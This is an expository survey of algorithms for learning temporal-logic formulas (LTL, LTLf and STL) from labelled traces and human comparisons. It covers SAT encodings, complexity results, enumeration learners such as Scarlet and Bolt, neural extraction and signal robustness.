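# Learning temporal-logic objectives from labelled traces and human comparisons

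## Traces, temporal logics and the learning problem

Temporal logics are formal languages for describing the order and timing of events, such as that a door always closes after it opens, or that a robot never enters a restricted area before it has permission. The best known is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for specifying concurrent programs. Engineers use it to verify software and hardware and to monitor running systems, and researchers in robotics and machine learning have begun to use it to state what a system should do.

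All of these uses require someone to write a formula, which is hard. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) describes the work as tedious and error-prone, and the shortage of usable formulas as a major bottleneck. But people who know no logic can often judge a behaviour when they see it, so researchers have looked for algorithms that infer the formula from such judgements.

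### Why a score on the current state falls short

Consider the example of a robot that must pick up a parcel and then deliver it. Reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns behaviour by maximising a numerical reward, usually assumes that the reward is Markov, meaning that the reward for each step depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In this example, the state is only the robot's position in a corridor of three cells, with the pickup point P at one end, the drop-off D at the other and the robot starting in the middle. Four moves are enough for two round trips from the middle to either end. A sensible reward should favour visiting P and then D over both visiting D and then P and visiting P twice.

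No Markov reward does this. Write a for the reward of a round trip to P, b for a round trip to D, and γ for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. The three behaviours earn:

- P, then D: a + γ²b
- D, then P: b + γ²a
- P twice: a + γ²a

The first beats the second only if a is larger than b, and it beats the third only if b is larger than a. (Without discounting, the first two always tie.) Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved more generally, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, that some orderings of behaviours fit no Markov reward on the given states. One of their simple examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid whose states are coordinates.

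The problem is the choice of state. If the state includes one more bit, recording whether the robot is carrying the parcel, a reward of 1 for reaching D while carrying it is enough. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes the same point about one of the counterexamples of Abel and colleagues, which can be removed by a simple procedure for building richer states. In *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* (2017), Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi use the example of a robot that should bring coffee only after a request. The reward is Markov again once the state records the request.

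One way to add such memory is a reward machine, a small finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a coffee-delivery machine whose first state gives no reward. When the robot gets the coffee, the machine moves to a second state, which gives a reward on delivery. The reward is Markov over the pair of environment state and machine state. Somebody still has to decide what the machine should remember, and a temporal formula compactly states the requirement that determines this.

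### Traces and the operators of LTL

A proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each time step. For the parcel robot, let p stand for "the robot picks up the parcel" and d for "the robot delivers the parcel". A trace is a record of a behaviour, one entry per step, and each entry is the set of propositions true at that step. In the example trace below, the robot moves, picks up, moves and delivers, with steps numbered from 0:

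∅ ; {p} ; ∅ ; {d}

A labelling function turns raw positions or camera images into these sets, and most of the literature assumes it is perfect. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, point out that real detectors make mistakes and that a learner that treats their output as correct learns the wrong task.

LTL adds four operators about time to the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "implies"). The last two columns give a formula that is true and one that is false at step 0 of the example trace.

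| Operator | Reading | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| X φ ("next") | φ holds at the next step | X p | X d |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ holds now or at some later step | F d | F (p ∧ d) |
| G φ ("always") | φ holds now and at every later step | G ¬(p ∧ d) | G ¬d |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | ¬d U p | ¬p U d |

X and U are the only basic temporal operators. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at step 0.

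U is stricter than the English word "until" because it requires ψ to happen eventually. Read with U, "The robot waits until the lift comes" is false if the lift never comes. *Weak until*, written W, drops this requirement. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misread LTL, found that some respondents read U as W.

The formula F (p ∧ F d) expresses the parcel task, including the order of pickup and delivery, which F p ∧ F d leaves open. We can evaluate it from the inside out. On the example trace, F d is true at all four steps and p only at step 1, so p ∧ F d is true only at step 1 and the whole formula is true at steps 0 and 1. If the robot instead delivers at step 1 and picks up at step 3, p and F d are never true at the same step, so the formula is false.

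F (p ∧ F d) is true of a one-step trace {p, d}, since "eventually" includes the present. F (p ∧ X F d) excludes this trace by requiring the delivery to come at a later step than the pickup. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses a different formula for a similar robot, G (p → X (¬p U d)), which means that a delivery follows every pickup with no other pickup in between. A robot that never picks anything up satisfies it. All of these formulas are fair translations of "pick up, then deliver", and they differ only on traces that the person who gave the instruction probably never thought about.

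### Traces that end

Pnueli's LTL describes infinite traces. A learning algorithm can store one if it eventually repeats: Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, keep a finite beginning and a finite loop. But a delivery run ends, and for such records there is LTLf, which has the same formulas and reads them over finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give its semantics. If the last step is number n, two clauses mention the end:

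- X φ is true at step i exactly when i < n and φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at step i exactly when there is a step j, with i ≤ j ≤ n, at which ψ is true, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j.

Under the first clause, X φ requires that a next step exists and that φ holds there. X φ is therefore false at the last step whatever φ is, and even "X true" is false there. Its negation, ¬X true, holds at the last step and nowhere else, which makes it useful for marking the end of a trace. On infinite traces, ¬X φ and X ¬φ are equivalent. Campbell and Greenberg (2021), in *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic*, show that on finite traces the two agree everywhere except at the last step.

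Suppose the robot must never pick up twice in a row. If it obeys this rule but the trace ends with a pickup, G (p → X ¬p) is false on the trace, while G (p → ¬X p) is true. The general fix is the formula ¬X ¬φ, called *weak next*, which holds at the last step for every φ and agrees with X φ at every other step.

Some formulas that differ on infinite traces also become equivalent on finite ones. On infinite traces, G F d means that the robot delivers infinitely often, while F G d means that from some point on it delivers at every step. De Giacomo and Vardi observe that on a finite trace both mean only that d holds at the last step. A formula copied from a textbook on infinite traces can therefore mean something quite different when a learner applies it to finite recorded runs.

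LTLf connects back to rewards through automata, finite-state machines that read a trace and accept or reject it. A standard construction turns an LTLf formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. For F (p ∧ X F d), three states are enough: nothing yet, picked up, and delivered. The "picked up" state is the "carrying" bit from the corridor, but derived from the formula. *Do It for HER* (2026) explains that the automaton state holds everything about the past that the reward depends on. De Giacomo and Vardi proved such a construction correct for a more expressive relative of LTLf, and Brafman and colleagues use it to build the enlarged state. In the worst case, the automaton is doubly exponential in the size of the formula, though they report that its size is manageable in most cases.

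### Signals instead of propositions

Propositions represent speeds and distances poorly. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces propositions with inequalities on real-valued signals and attaches a time interval to each temporal operator. Let x be the robot's distance to the drop-off in metres. The formula F[0,10] (x < 0.5) means that the robot is less than half a metre from the drop-off at some moment in the next ten seconds.

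Suppose readings taken every two seconds, starting at 0, are 6.0, 4.1, 2.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The formula is true because the reading at 8 seconds is 0.3, but F[0,6] (x < 0.5) is false. Operators can be nested, with the inner interval counted from the time the outer operator selects. For example, F[0,8] G[0,2] (x < 0.5) requires the robot to arrive within eight seconds and then stay close for two. Judging by the readings at 8 and 10 seconds, it does. Since x is a number, one can also measure the margin by which a signal satisfies a formula, called robustness.

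### Samples, consistency and size

The learner receives a finite set of traces, called a sample, in which a person has labelled each trace positive (good) or negative (bad). A formula is consistent with the sample when every positive trace satisfies it and every negative trace violates it.

Several formulas can be consistent with the same few labels. Roy and Huang begin one run of their algorithm with two labelled traces, {p} ; {d}, which the user accepts, and the single step {p, d}, which the user rejects. Their intended formula G (p → X (¬p U d)) is consistent with both labels, but so are X d and ¬d. The last means only "no delivery at step 0", which is useless as a description of the job. If the user also rejects {p} ; {p} ; {d}, that rules out ¬d but not X d. The version space is the set of formulas in the searched class that are consistent with the labels so far, and each new label can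 only shrink it.

At the other extreme, a consistent formula exists for every sample in which no trace is both positive and negative. Neider and Gavran build one by describing, for each pair of positive and negative traces, the first point at which the two differ. The resulting formula only restates the data, which is one reason most learners look for a small formula instead.

Formula size is commonly measured in two ways. Neider and Gavran, and later Neider and Roy, count distinct subformulas, so a repeated subformula counts once. Roy and Huang count the nodes of the syntax tree, including repeats, but treat a negated proposition such as ¬q as a single node. Unless stated otherwise, "formula size" here means the second measure.

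The formula (p U G q) ∨ X (G q) has eight tree nodes (∨, U, p, G, q, X, G, q) but only six distinct subformulas, because G q and the q inside it each occur twice. With more sharing, the gap can become exponential, as Neider and Roy note. The subformula count can also be the larger of the two. G (p → F ¬q) has tree size 5, with ¬q counted as one node, but six distinct subformulas, because q and ¬q count separately. The two formulas are therefore equal in size by subformula count, but the second is much smaller by tree size, so two learners that use different measures can return different formulas as "the smallest consistent formula" for the same sample.

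### What labels, demonstrations and comparisons reveal

A binary label marks a trace as acceptable or unacceptable but, as Roy and Huang point out, does not give the reason. A rejected trace may have events in the wrong order, lack a required event or contain a forbidden one.

A demonstration is a trace that a person produces. It shows one good way of doing the task, but not which features of the trace matter. The demonstrator may have taken the left-hand corridor because the task requires it, or by chance. A demonstration also contains no bad behaviour for contrast. Abel and colleagues remark that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour, often narrows the reward down only to a class of equivalent ones.

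That can be sufficient when there is enough behaviour to observe. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), an expert controls a warehouse robot that repeatedly visits a pickup point and then a drop-off while avoiding a danger zone. From the expert's policy on histories of depth nine, the algorithm found 12 reward machines that fit, all identical to the true one except for the names of the labels. However, an expert's policy over all such histories is much more data than a few recorded runs.

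A pairwise comparison is a person's statement that one of two traces is better. It can separate behaviours that share a label. Abel and colleagues give the example of a small grid with a goal and a fire. Walking into the fire and standing still at the start both fail to reach the goal, but anyone would prefer standing still. A four-step delivery and a twelve-step delivery may both be labelled "good", and only a comparison shows that the faster one is better. A comparison does not show whether either trace is acceptable, since the better of the two may still be unacceptable. Even so, *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) uses comparisons, together with checks of proposed answers, to learn whole reward machines.

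These differences in evidence lead to two learning tasks. Labels suit the search for a formula that separates good traces from bad, and the learner must choose which of the many such formulas to return. Comparisons fit less directly, because a formula is either true or false of a trace and so cannot rank two traces that both satisfy it. A learner can attach weights to the parts of a formula, so that satisfying traces receive different scores, and fit the weights to people's choices. Alternatively, it can keep several candidate formulas and use the choices to decide among them.

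## Searching for the smallest LTL formula that separates two sets of traces

Trying all formulas in order of size would find the smallest consistent one, but the number of formulas grows quickly. With two propositions and the operators X, F, G, ∧ and ∨, there are 2 formulas of size 1, 26 of size 3, 658 of size 5 and 119,118 of size 8. Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021), in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, note that the count grows like 7 to the power of the size, which gives tens of billions of formulas at size 15. The learners below differ mainly in how they avoid checking formulas one at a time.

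### One satisfiability problem per size

Neider and Gavran search with a SAT solver, a program that takes a propositional formula and either finds values for its variables that make it true or proves that none exist. For n = 1, 2, 3, ..., their algorithm builds a propositional formula Φₙ that has a solution exactly when some LTL formula with n distinct subformulas is consistent with the sample. When the solver finds a solution, the algorithm reads the LTL formula off the values of the variables and stops. This formula is minimal because the solver has already ruled out every smaller size.

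To build Φₙ, give the subformulas numbers from 1 to n so that each has a higher number than its parts. For F (p ∧ X F d), one such numbering is p, d, F d, X F d, p ∧ X F d and finally the whole formula, which is number 6. Number n is always the whole formula and number 1 is always a proposition. Call the numbered subformulas nodes. The learner does not know the formula yet, so Φₙ has variables for everything that could be true of it:

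- x(i, λ) means that node i has the label λ, which is a proposition or an operator.
- l(i, j) means that node j is the left child of node i, and r(i, j) that it is the right child.
- y(i, t) means that the subformula at node i is true at step t. Each trace in the sample has its own set of these variables.

One group of constraints makes the x, l and r variables describe a formula. Each node has exactly one label, each node except node 1 has exactly one left child and one right child, both with lower numbers than the node itself, and node 1 is a proposition. The encoding ignores the right child of an operator that takes one argument and both children of a proposition.

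A second group of constraints relates the y variables to the meaning of the labels. Let m be the last step of a finite trace, and let node i have left child j and, if its label is a binary operator, right child k.

- If the label is a proposition, y(i, t) is true at exactly the steps where the trace contains that proposition.
- If the label is ¬, y(i, t) is the opposite of y(j, t). The other Boolean connectives work in the same way.
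- If the label is X, y(i, t) equals y(j, t + 1) for every t before m, and y(i, m) is false.
- If the label is F, y(i, t) is true when at least one of y(j, t), y(j, t + 1), …, y(j, m) is true.
- If the label is U, y(i, t) is true when there is a step t′ between t and m for which y(k, t′) is true and y(j, t), …, y(j, t′ − 1) are all true.

Neider and Gavran write these constraints for infinite traces that eventually repeat a loop. X at the last stored step refers to the first step of the loop, and the rule for U must also cover the steps around the loop. They give the rule for U but not for F, which abbreviates a U formula. The rules above use Neider and Roy's finite-trace versions of X and U.

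The last constraints bring in the labels: y(n, 0) must be true for every positive trace and false for every negative one.

#### A worked example

Suppose the sample has one positive trace, {p} ; {d}, in which the robot picks up and then delivers, and one negative trace, {p} ; ∅, in which it picks up and then does nothing.

For n = 1, the only node is a proposition. If it is p, y(1, 0) is true on both traces but must be false on the negative one. If it is d, y(1, 0) is false on both traces but must be true on the positive one. Φ₁ therefore has no solution.

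For n = 2, node 1 is again p or d, and is the only possible child of node 2. Both traces contain p at step 0 and nowhere else, so a formula built from p alone has the same values on both and cannot separate them. Node 1 must therefore be d. The table gives the values at steps 0 and 1 for each one-argument operator applied to d, with 1 for true.

| Node 2 | On {p} ; {d} | On {p} ; ∅ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
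| ¬d | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | accepts the negative trace |
| X d | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | consistent |
| F d | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | consistent |
| G d | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | rejects the positive trace |

Binary operators give no solutions, since both arguments must be d. The formulas d ∧ d, d ∨ d and d U d have the same values as d, and d → d is true everywhere. So Φ₂ has two solutions, X d and F d, and the solver may return either.

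"Deliver at the next step" forbids the robot any pause, while "deliver at some point" allows a pause of any length, so the trace {p} ; ∅ ; {d} would distinguish them. Neider and Gavran impose no preference among consistent formulas of minimal size, but they point out that one can query the algorithm again for other formulas. A later section discusses whether the smallest formula is a good guess.

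#### What the encoding costs

Φₙ has on the order of n² + n·|S| variables, where |S| is the total length of the traces. Its length grows with n³ and with the cube of the length of each trace. Both cubes come from U, whose constraint covers every choice of a node and its two children and, for each, every choice of a starting step, a step where the right side holds and a step in between. The algorithm always terminates because every sample without contradictions has a consistent formula.

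Neider and Gavran tested it on 192 samples generated from formulas common in verification, such as G ¬p₀ and F p₁ → (p₀ U p₁). Each trace had ten stored steps and included one extra proposition that the formula didn't use. The total length of a sample ranged from 50 to 5,000 steps. The solver often ran out of time on samples longer than about 2,000 steps, or about 200 traces.

A second algorithm handles larger samples by giving up minimality. It runs the SAT search on small random subsets of the sample, collecting short formulas until, for every pair of a positive and a negative trace, at least one formula separates the two. It then learns a decision tree whose inner nodes test these formulas. Each path through the tree is a conjunction of tests, and the disjunction of the paths ending in "true" is a single LTL formula consistent with the sample. With subsets of three traces per class, the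 algorithm finished all 192 samples in 21 seconds on average. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as the minimal ones. About 70% were the same size, and a few were four times as large.

Larger subsets gave smaller trees but more timeouts. Under the more aggressive of two sampling strategies, with subsets of ten, the average tree had 1.06 inner nodes, and 21 of the 192 runs timed out. A tree with one inner node is a single formula from the collection, possibly negated. Neider and Gavran noticed that this was often the formula that had generated the sample, so a few traces were enough to identify it. This suggests that the test formulas are easy to learn, since they are short and the traces are random.

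#### The same encoding from automata

Alberto Camacho and Sheila McIlraith published another SAT-based learner in 2019 that starts from alternating automata. Unlike an ordinary automaton, which is in one state at a time, an alternating automaton can continue in several states at once and require all of them to accept, or continue in any one of several. This suits temporal formulas because each subformula can have its own state. For G (p → F d), the automaton always stays in the state for the whole formula, and whenever it reads a pickup without a delivery, it also enters a state for F d, which it can leave only by reading a delivery.

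Alternating automata can express more than LTL. The ones that match LTL are the "counter-free" ones, which cannot check, for example, whether the number of pickups is even. Neider and Roy observe that when Camacho and McIlraith restrict the search to counter-free automata, their encoding becomes almost identical to that of Neider and Gavran. The algorithm also has the same guarantees, returning a minimal consistent formula whenever a consistent formula exists.

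Later work kept the encoding but changed how the search is done. According to Neider and Roy, Heinz Riener computes the possible shapes of the formula before filling in any operators, which splits the search into parts that could run in parallel. Others moved the encoding to program-synthesis tools or to answer set programming, a form of logic programming. All of these methods still find a smallest formula.

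### Why no exact method is fast in general

A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution can be checked quickly and a fast algorithm for the problem would yield fast algorithms for thousands of others, for which researchers have found none despite decades of work. "Fast" means in time polynomial in the size of the input. The relevant problem is to decide whether a sample has a consistent formula of size at most k.

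Fijalkow and Lagarde began the study of this problem with three fragments, meaning sets of formulas that use only certain operators: X with ∧, F with ∧, and F and X with both ∧ and ∨. The problem is NP-complete for all three. In their setting, which is a little simpler than the usual one, traces are finite, exactly one proposition (a "letter") is true at each step, and formulas contain neither negation nor U. A formula's size is the number of nodes in its syntax tree.

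The proof for X with ∧ shows that the difficulty lies in choosing which positions to check. For example, the positive trace might be aaaa and the negative traces baaa, bbaa, abba and aaab. A formula with only X and ∧ can only require certain letters at certain positions, and since aaaa has to satisfy it, those letters must all be a. The learner has to choose positions so that each negative trace has a b at one of them. Position 4 is needed to rule out aaab. Position 1 rules out baaa and bbaa, position 2 rules out bbaa and abba, and position 3 rules out only abba, so no single one of these rules out all three remaining traces. Positions 1, 2 and 4 together rule out all the negative traces, which gives a ∧ X (a ∧ X X a), with eight nodes.

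This is the set cover problem, which is to pick as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every item. The positions are the sets, the negative traces are the items, and each additional position adds two nodes to the formula, a letter and a ∧. Any set cover problem can be written as a sample in this way, and set cover is NP-complete.

If the learner may also use G, the example no longer works, because G a separates the traces with two nodes. So a hardness result for a small fragment may not hold for a larger one. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) avoids this problem by embedding the original traces in much longer ones, built so that each negative trace is a suffix of the positive one. Any G formula that is true of the positive trace is then true of the negative ones as well. The construction also repeats one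 long block so many times that no small formula can distinguish one more repetition from one fewer, which makes F useless too. A learner with all the operators then does no better than one with only X and ∧.

Constructions of this kind lead to a complexity classification of all 32 fragments of LTL built from F, G, X, ∧ and ∨. The exact search is NP-complete for every fragment that contains X with ∧, X with ∨, F with ∧, or G with ∨, even with only two or three letters. All other fragments have polynomial algorithms if the set of letters is fixed, but these fragments are too weak to be of much use. For instance, every satisfiable formula built from G and ∧ is equivalent to a or G a for a single letter a.

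| Fragment | Finding a smallest formula | Getting close in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| F, G and X without ∧ or ∨ | polynomial | not needed |
| G with ∧ | polynomial | not needed |
| F with ∨ | polynomial for a fixed set of letters, NP-complete otherwise | no method known |
| X with ∧ | NP-complete | within a factor of 3, but not arbitrarily close |
| X with ∨ | NP-complete | within a factor of 2s + 1 for s letters, but not arbitrarily close |
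| F with ∧ | NP-complete | not within about ln(n) for n negative traces, if the set of letters is not fixed |
| G with ∨ | NP-complete | no method known |

The limits in the last column hold unless every NP-complete problem has a polynomial algorithm. The factor of 3 corrects an earlier result. In 2021, Fijalkow and Lagarde gave a greedy algorithm for X with ∧ that came within a factor of log(n) of the smallest formula, and they claimed that no polynomial algorithm could do better. The greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the position that rules out the most remaining negative traces. No polynomial algorithm can get much closer than a factor of ln(n) to the smallest *number of positions*, but the size of the formula also includes all the X's needed to reach the last position, and there are never more chosen positions than steps up to the last one. An algorithm can therefore try every last position,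 and with the right one, even a formula that demands a letter at every step is less than three times the smallest size.

For F with ∧, the 2021 paper also announced an algorithm that comes within a factor of n. The longer version does not mention this algorithm and states that nothing is known about such upper bounds outside the two fragments with X, so it is safer not to rely on the 2021 claim.

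Neither paper covers U. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) proves hardness for full LTL by reducing propositional satisfiability to the learning problem. Neider and Gavran reduce in the opposite direction, since they solve the learning problem with a SAT solver. In *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024) show that learning LTL is NP-complete when the formula may contain any number of binary operators, and that the complexity changes when this number is bounded. Their setting differs from that of Mascle and colleagues, who still list the case with U as open for formulas without negation.

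These are worst-case results. The simple enumeration that Mascle and colleagues describe takes time exponential in the size of the formula but only linear in the number and the length of the traces. A large sample is therefore manageable if a small formula separates the traces. Large formulas take much longer to find, and the newer learners concentrate on that problem.

### Faster searches

The fastest current learners also rely on set cover. Suppose a learner has generated many small formulas, none of them consistent. It can then search for a combination of them, using ∧ and ∨, that is true of exactly the positive traces in the sample. This is the Boolean set cover problem, sometimes called Boolean subset cover. If φ₁ is true of the first positive trace only, φ₂ of the other two positive traces and one negative one, and φ₃ of the same two positive traces and a different negative one, then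 φ₁ ∨ (φ₂ ∧ φ₃) is consistent. The search uses only the size of each small formula and the set of traces that satisfy it, so the learner no longer has to deal with time.

#### Scarlet

Ritam Raha, Rajarshi Roy, Nathanaël Fijalkow and Daniel Neider introduced this two-part method in 2022 with a tool named Scarlet. Its small formulas are *directed* formulas, which describe events in the order they occur, with either a fixed number of steps or an unspecified delay between one event and the next. F (p ∧ X F d), the formula for "pick up and later deliver", is directed, and so is F (p ∧ X (q ∧ X r)), which requires p, q and r at three consecutive steps. Scarlet enumerates directed formulas and joins them by Boolean subset cover.

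Scarlet is an anytime algorithm. It returns a consistent formula, then progressively smaller ones, so one can stop it early and keep the best result so far. Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, state that if Scarlet runs to the end, its last formula is minimal within the fragment of LTL it searches. A smaller LTL formula may still exist outside that fragment. Neider and Roy claim only that Scarlet's formulas are consistent with the traces.

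#### Merging formulas that behave alike

In 2024, Mojtaba Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Martin Berger presented a learner that enumerates all LTLf formulas in order of size on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many simple operations in parallel. It stores each formula as a table of bits, with one row per trace and one bit per step, and a bit is 1 where the formula is true. Evaluation is fast because each operator takes only a few bit operations. For example, the learner gets the table for X φ by shifting each row of the table for φ one place to the left.

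If two formulas have the same table, swapping one for the other inside a larger formula doesn't change the larger formula's table. The learner therefore keeps only one of them to build on. In the two-trace example above, F d and p U d have the same table, with bits 1, 1 on the positive trace and 0, 0 on the negative one. The sample has four steps in total, so there are at most 16 different tables.

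The first bit of each row is enough to decide whether a formula is consistent, but the other bits matter when the formula becomes part of a larger one. Even though X d and F d have the same first bits, X X d is false of the positive trace and X F d is true of it.

Even with merging, the enumeration finds a smallest formula if it reaches that size. Size is again the number of tree nodes, with ¬ counted as a node here. Memory limits the search because the learner has to store every table to recognise repeats, and longer traces make tables larger and repeats rarer. Bathie and colleagues put the practical limit at about size 8 for their version on an ordinary processor.

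Beyond the limit, the GPU learner falls back on divide and conquer. It splits either the positive or the negative traces into two halves, learns a formula for each half, and joins the two formulas with ∨ if it split the positive traces or ∧ if it split the negative ones. The joined formula is consistent, but there may well be a smaller one.

#### When to stop enumerating

If enumeration finds no separating formula up to size 12, there may be one at size 13 or none at all. In full LTL this is not a serious worry, because the formula that restates the data sets an upper limit on the size, but it is a problem when the learner may use only some of the operators. Bordais and Neider (2025), in *A framework for computing upper bounds in passive learning settings*, point out that many enumerative learners come without a termination argument. They supply one by showing that if a consistent formula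 exists, the smallest has at most as many distinct subformulas as there are different meanings a formula can have on the sample.

For finite traces, the meaning of a formula is its table of bits. A smallest formula never contains two different subformulas with the same table, because replacing the larger with the smaller would save at least one subformula. Its size is therefore at most the number of possible tables. In the two-trace example this bound is 16, so an enumeration that finds no separating formula up to size 16 can stop.

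The bound doubles with every additional step in the sample, so for 20 traces of 16 steps it is 2³²⁰, too large to use as a stopping rule. Bordais and Neider showed that the bound cannot be much lower in general by finding a fragment of LTL over infinite repeating traces for which it almost matches the true size. But for the fragments without U in the table above, Mascle and colleagues proved that on finite traces, a consistent formula of polynomial size exists whenever any consistent formula exists.

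#### Bolt

Bolt, a learner by Bathie and colleagues, runs on an ordinary processor and works in three stages, combining enumeration with Boolean set cover.

1. It enumerates all LTLf formulas up to size 8, merging those with the same table. If one of them is consistent, Bolt returns it, and it is minimal.
2. Otherwise, it keeps only the first bit of each row, since it will combine the formulas only with ∧ and ∨ from here on. More formulas now look alike. On 780 test tasks, this step reduced their number by a factor of 3.5 on average, and once by a factor of 48.
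3. It builds larger and larger combinations, but keeps only the 100 best of each size. The best are those that classify the most traces correctly. If this goes on too long without success, it falls back on divide and conquer.

Between the last two stages, Bolt also removes dominated formulas. One formula *dominates* another if it is no larger and correctly classifies every trace that the other does. Bolt can discard the dominated formula because replacing it with the better one in any combination built with ∧ and ∨ never makes the combination larger or less accurate. Comparing every pair among millions of formulas would take too long, so Bolt compares each one only with a few of the most accurate formulas of each size. With 50 of them, it cut the remaining set by another factor of 6.6.

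Some combination of the formulas using ∧ and ∨ separates the two sets exactly when, for every pair of a positive and a negative trace, at least one formula is true of the positive trace and false of the negative one. This is easy to check. Finding the smallest such combination is NP-complete, and Bolt does not attempt it, so it guarantees a smallest formula only up to size 8.

#### How they compare

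Bathie and colleagues collected 15,595 learning tasks in ten families, which include all the public benchmarks they knew of. For each task, a script picks a formula and generates 5, 20 or 100 positive traces and 5, 20 or 100 negative ones, each 16, 32 or 64 steps long. A learner solves the task if it returns a formula consistent with the traces within 60 seconds, even if that formula differs from the one the script picked. The GPU learner cannot handle traces of 64 steps, so the comparison with it covers only 11,038 tasks.

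| Tasks | Learner | Solved | Average time | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15,595 | Scarlet | 11,468 | 4.21 s | 1.15 |
| All 15,595 | Bolt | 14,374 | 2.05 s | 1.01 |
| 11,038 with shorter traces | GPU learner | 10,948 | 2.48 s | 1.09 |
| 11,038 with shorter traces | Bolt | 10,259 | 2.56 s | 1.02 |

The size ratio compares a formula with the smallest one that any of the three learners found for the same task. The true minimum may be smaller, so a ratio of 1.01 does not mean that the size of Bolt's formula is within 1% of it. Each learner's averages cover only the tasks it solved.

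Bolt performs better than Scarlet overall. Bathie and colleagues report that it was more than 100 times faster on over 70% of the tasks, and that its formula was at least as small in 98% of cases. The biggest gap is in a family of very hard tasks that have one positive trace and many negative traces that differ from it in a few bits. Bolt solved 304 of these 500 tasks and Scarlet solved 3. In the family of nested until formulas, such as a U (b U c), Scarlet solved 1,188 of 2,160 tasks, and its formulas were on average 1.7 times as large as the best known, probably because Scarlet's directed formulas contain no U.

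The exception is the family of formulas such as F a ∧ F b ∧ F c, which require several events in any order. On these, Scarlet solved 1,304 of 1,800 tasks and Bolt solved 1,082. Bathie and colleagues suggest that Scarlet does better because these formulas fit its fragment. That cannot be the whole explanation, since formulas that require several events in a fixed order also fit the fragment, and on those Bolt solved 1,182 of 1,256 tasks and Scarlet solved 532.

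The GPU learner solved 99% of the tasks it could run on, and Bolt solved 93%. But they ran on very different hardware, and the GPU learner needs about 0.75 seconds just to start. It also has fewer operators, so Bathie and colleagues think comparing formula sizes makes little sense. Fijalkow is an author of all three tools, and nobody has yet published an independent comparison on these tasks.

Bathie and colleagues also ran Bolt without the set cover stage. This version solved fewer tasks, but every formula it returned was minimal. Plain enumeration of this kind and the SAT encoding are still the methods to use when a user needs a guaranteed smallest formula, but neither works well when that formula is large.

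### Reading a formula off a neural network

A few learners train a neural network on the sample and then turn it into a formula. Neider and Roy list two, by Luo and colleagues (2022) and Wan and colleagues (2024). Both use graph neural networks, which repeatedly update the numbers at each node of a graph by combining them with those of neighbouring nodes.

A trace is a graph in the form of a chain, with each step linked to the next. Temporal operators suit this structure because their value at one step depends only on values at that step and the next. F φ is true now if φ is true now or F φ is true at the next step. φ U ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ U ψ is true at the next step. A network that passes numbers backwards along the chain can therefore compute a formula's truth values if it has the right weights.

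Such a network can be seen as a softened version of the SAT encoding. Each true-or-false variable x(i, λ) becomes a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly node i has the label λ. The variables that choose each node's children become weights in the same way. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the number of misclassified traces, instead of searching through separate formulas. The simplest way to get a formula after training is to take the label and children with the largest weights at each node.

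This last step can produce a formula that is inconsistent with the traces. Suppose the positive traces are {d} ; ∅ and ∅ ; {d}, the negative trace is ∅ ; ∅, and training ends with a weight of 0.55 on d and 0.45 on X d. The network scores the positive traces 0.55 and 0.45 and the negative trace 0, so a threshold of 0.4 classifies all three correctly. But the formula with the largest weight is d, which rejects the second positive trace. In effect, the network learned d ∨ X d, which needs more nodes than the network has. Training can also get stuck before the network classifies every trace correctly.

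For these reasons, the two neural learners are the only ones in Neider and Roy's comparison with no guarantee at all, but both tolerate samples in which some labels are wrong. Checking whether a learned formula is consistent with the sample takes very little time, so a user will notice a failure. However, a failure does not rule out a consistent formula of the same size, and the only way to find out whether one exists is to train again or switch to one of the exact methods.

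## Learning signal temporal logic formulas from real-valued signals

An LTL learner chooses among finitely many formulas of each size. An STL learner must also choose numbers, since "the speed is always at most c" is a different formula for every value of c. It therefore can't cover all the candidates by listing formulas in order of size. A true-or-false verdict on each signal helps little in choosing the numbers, because it doesn't show whether a threshold is slightly wrong or very wrong. Robustness does show this, and nearly all the learners below depend on it.

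### Computing robustness

Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler defined the standard measure in 2010, and *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes it as the one most commonly used in testing and monitoring. Its calculation starts with the margin of each inequality and works outwards through the formula. Here, v(t) is the value of the signal at time t.

- The robustness of v ≤ c at time t is c − v(t), and that of v ≥ c is v(t) − c.
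- The robustness of ¬φ is minus the robustness of φ.
- For φ ∧ ψ, take the smaller of the two values. For φ ∨ ψ, take the larger.
- For G[a,b] φ, take the smallest value that φ has between t + a and t + b. For F[a,b] φ, take the largest.
- For φ U[a,b] ψ, take each time t′ between t + a and t + b, and find the smaller of ψ's value at t′ and the lowest value of φ before t′. The result is the largest of these numbers.

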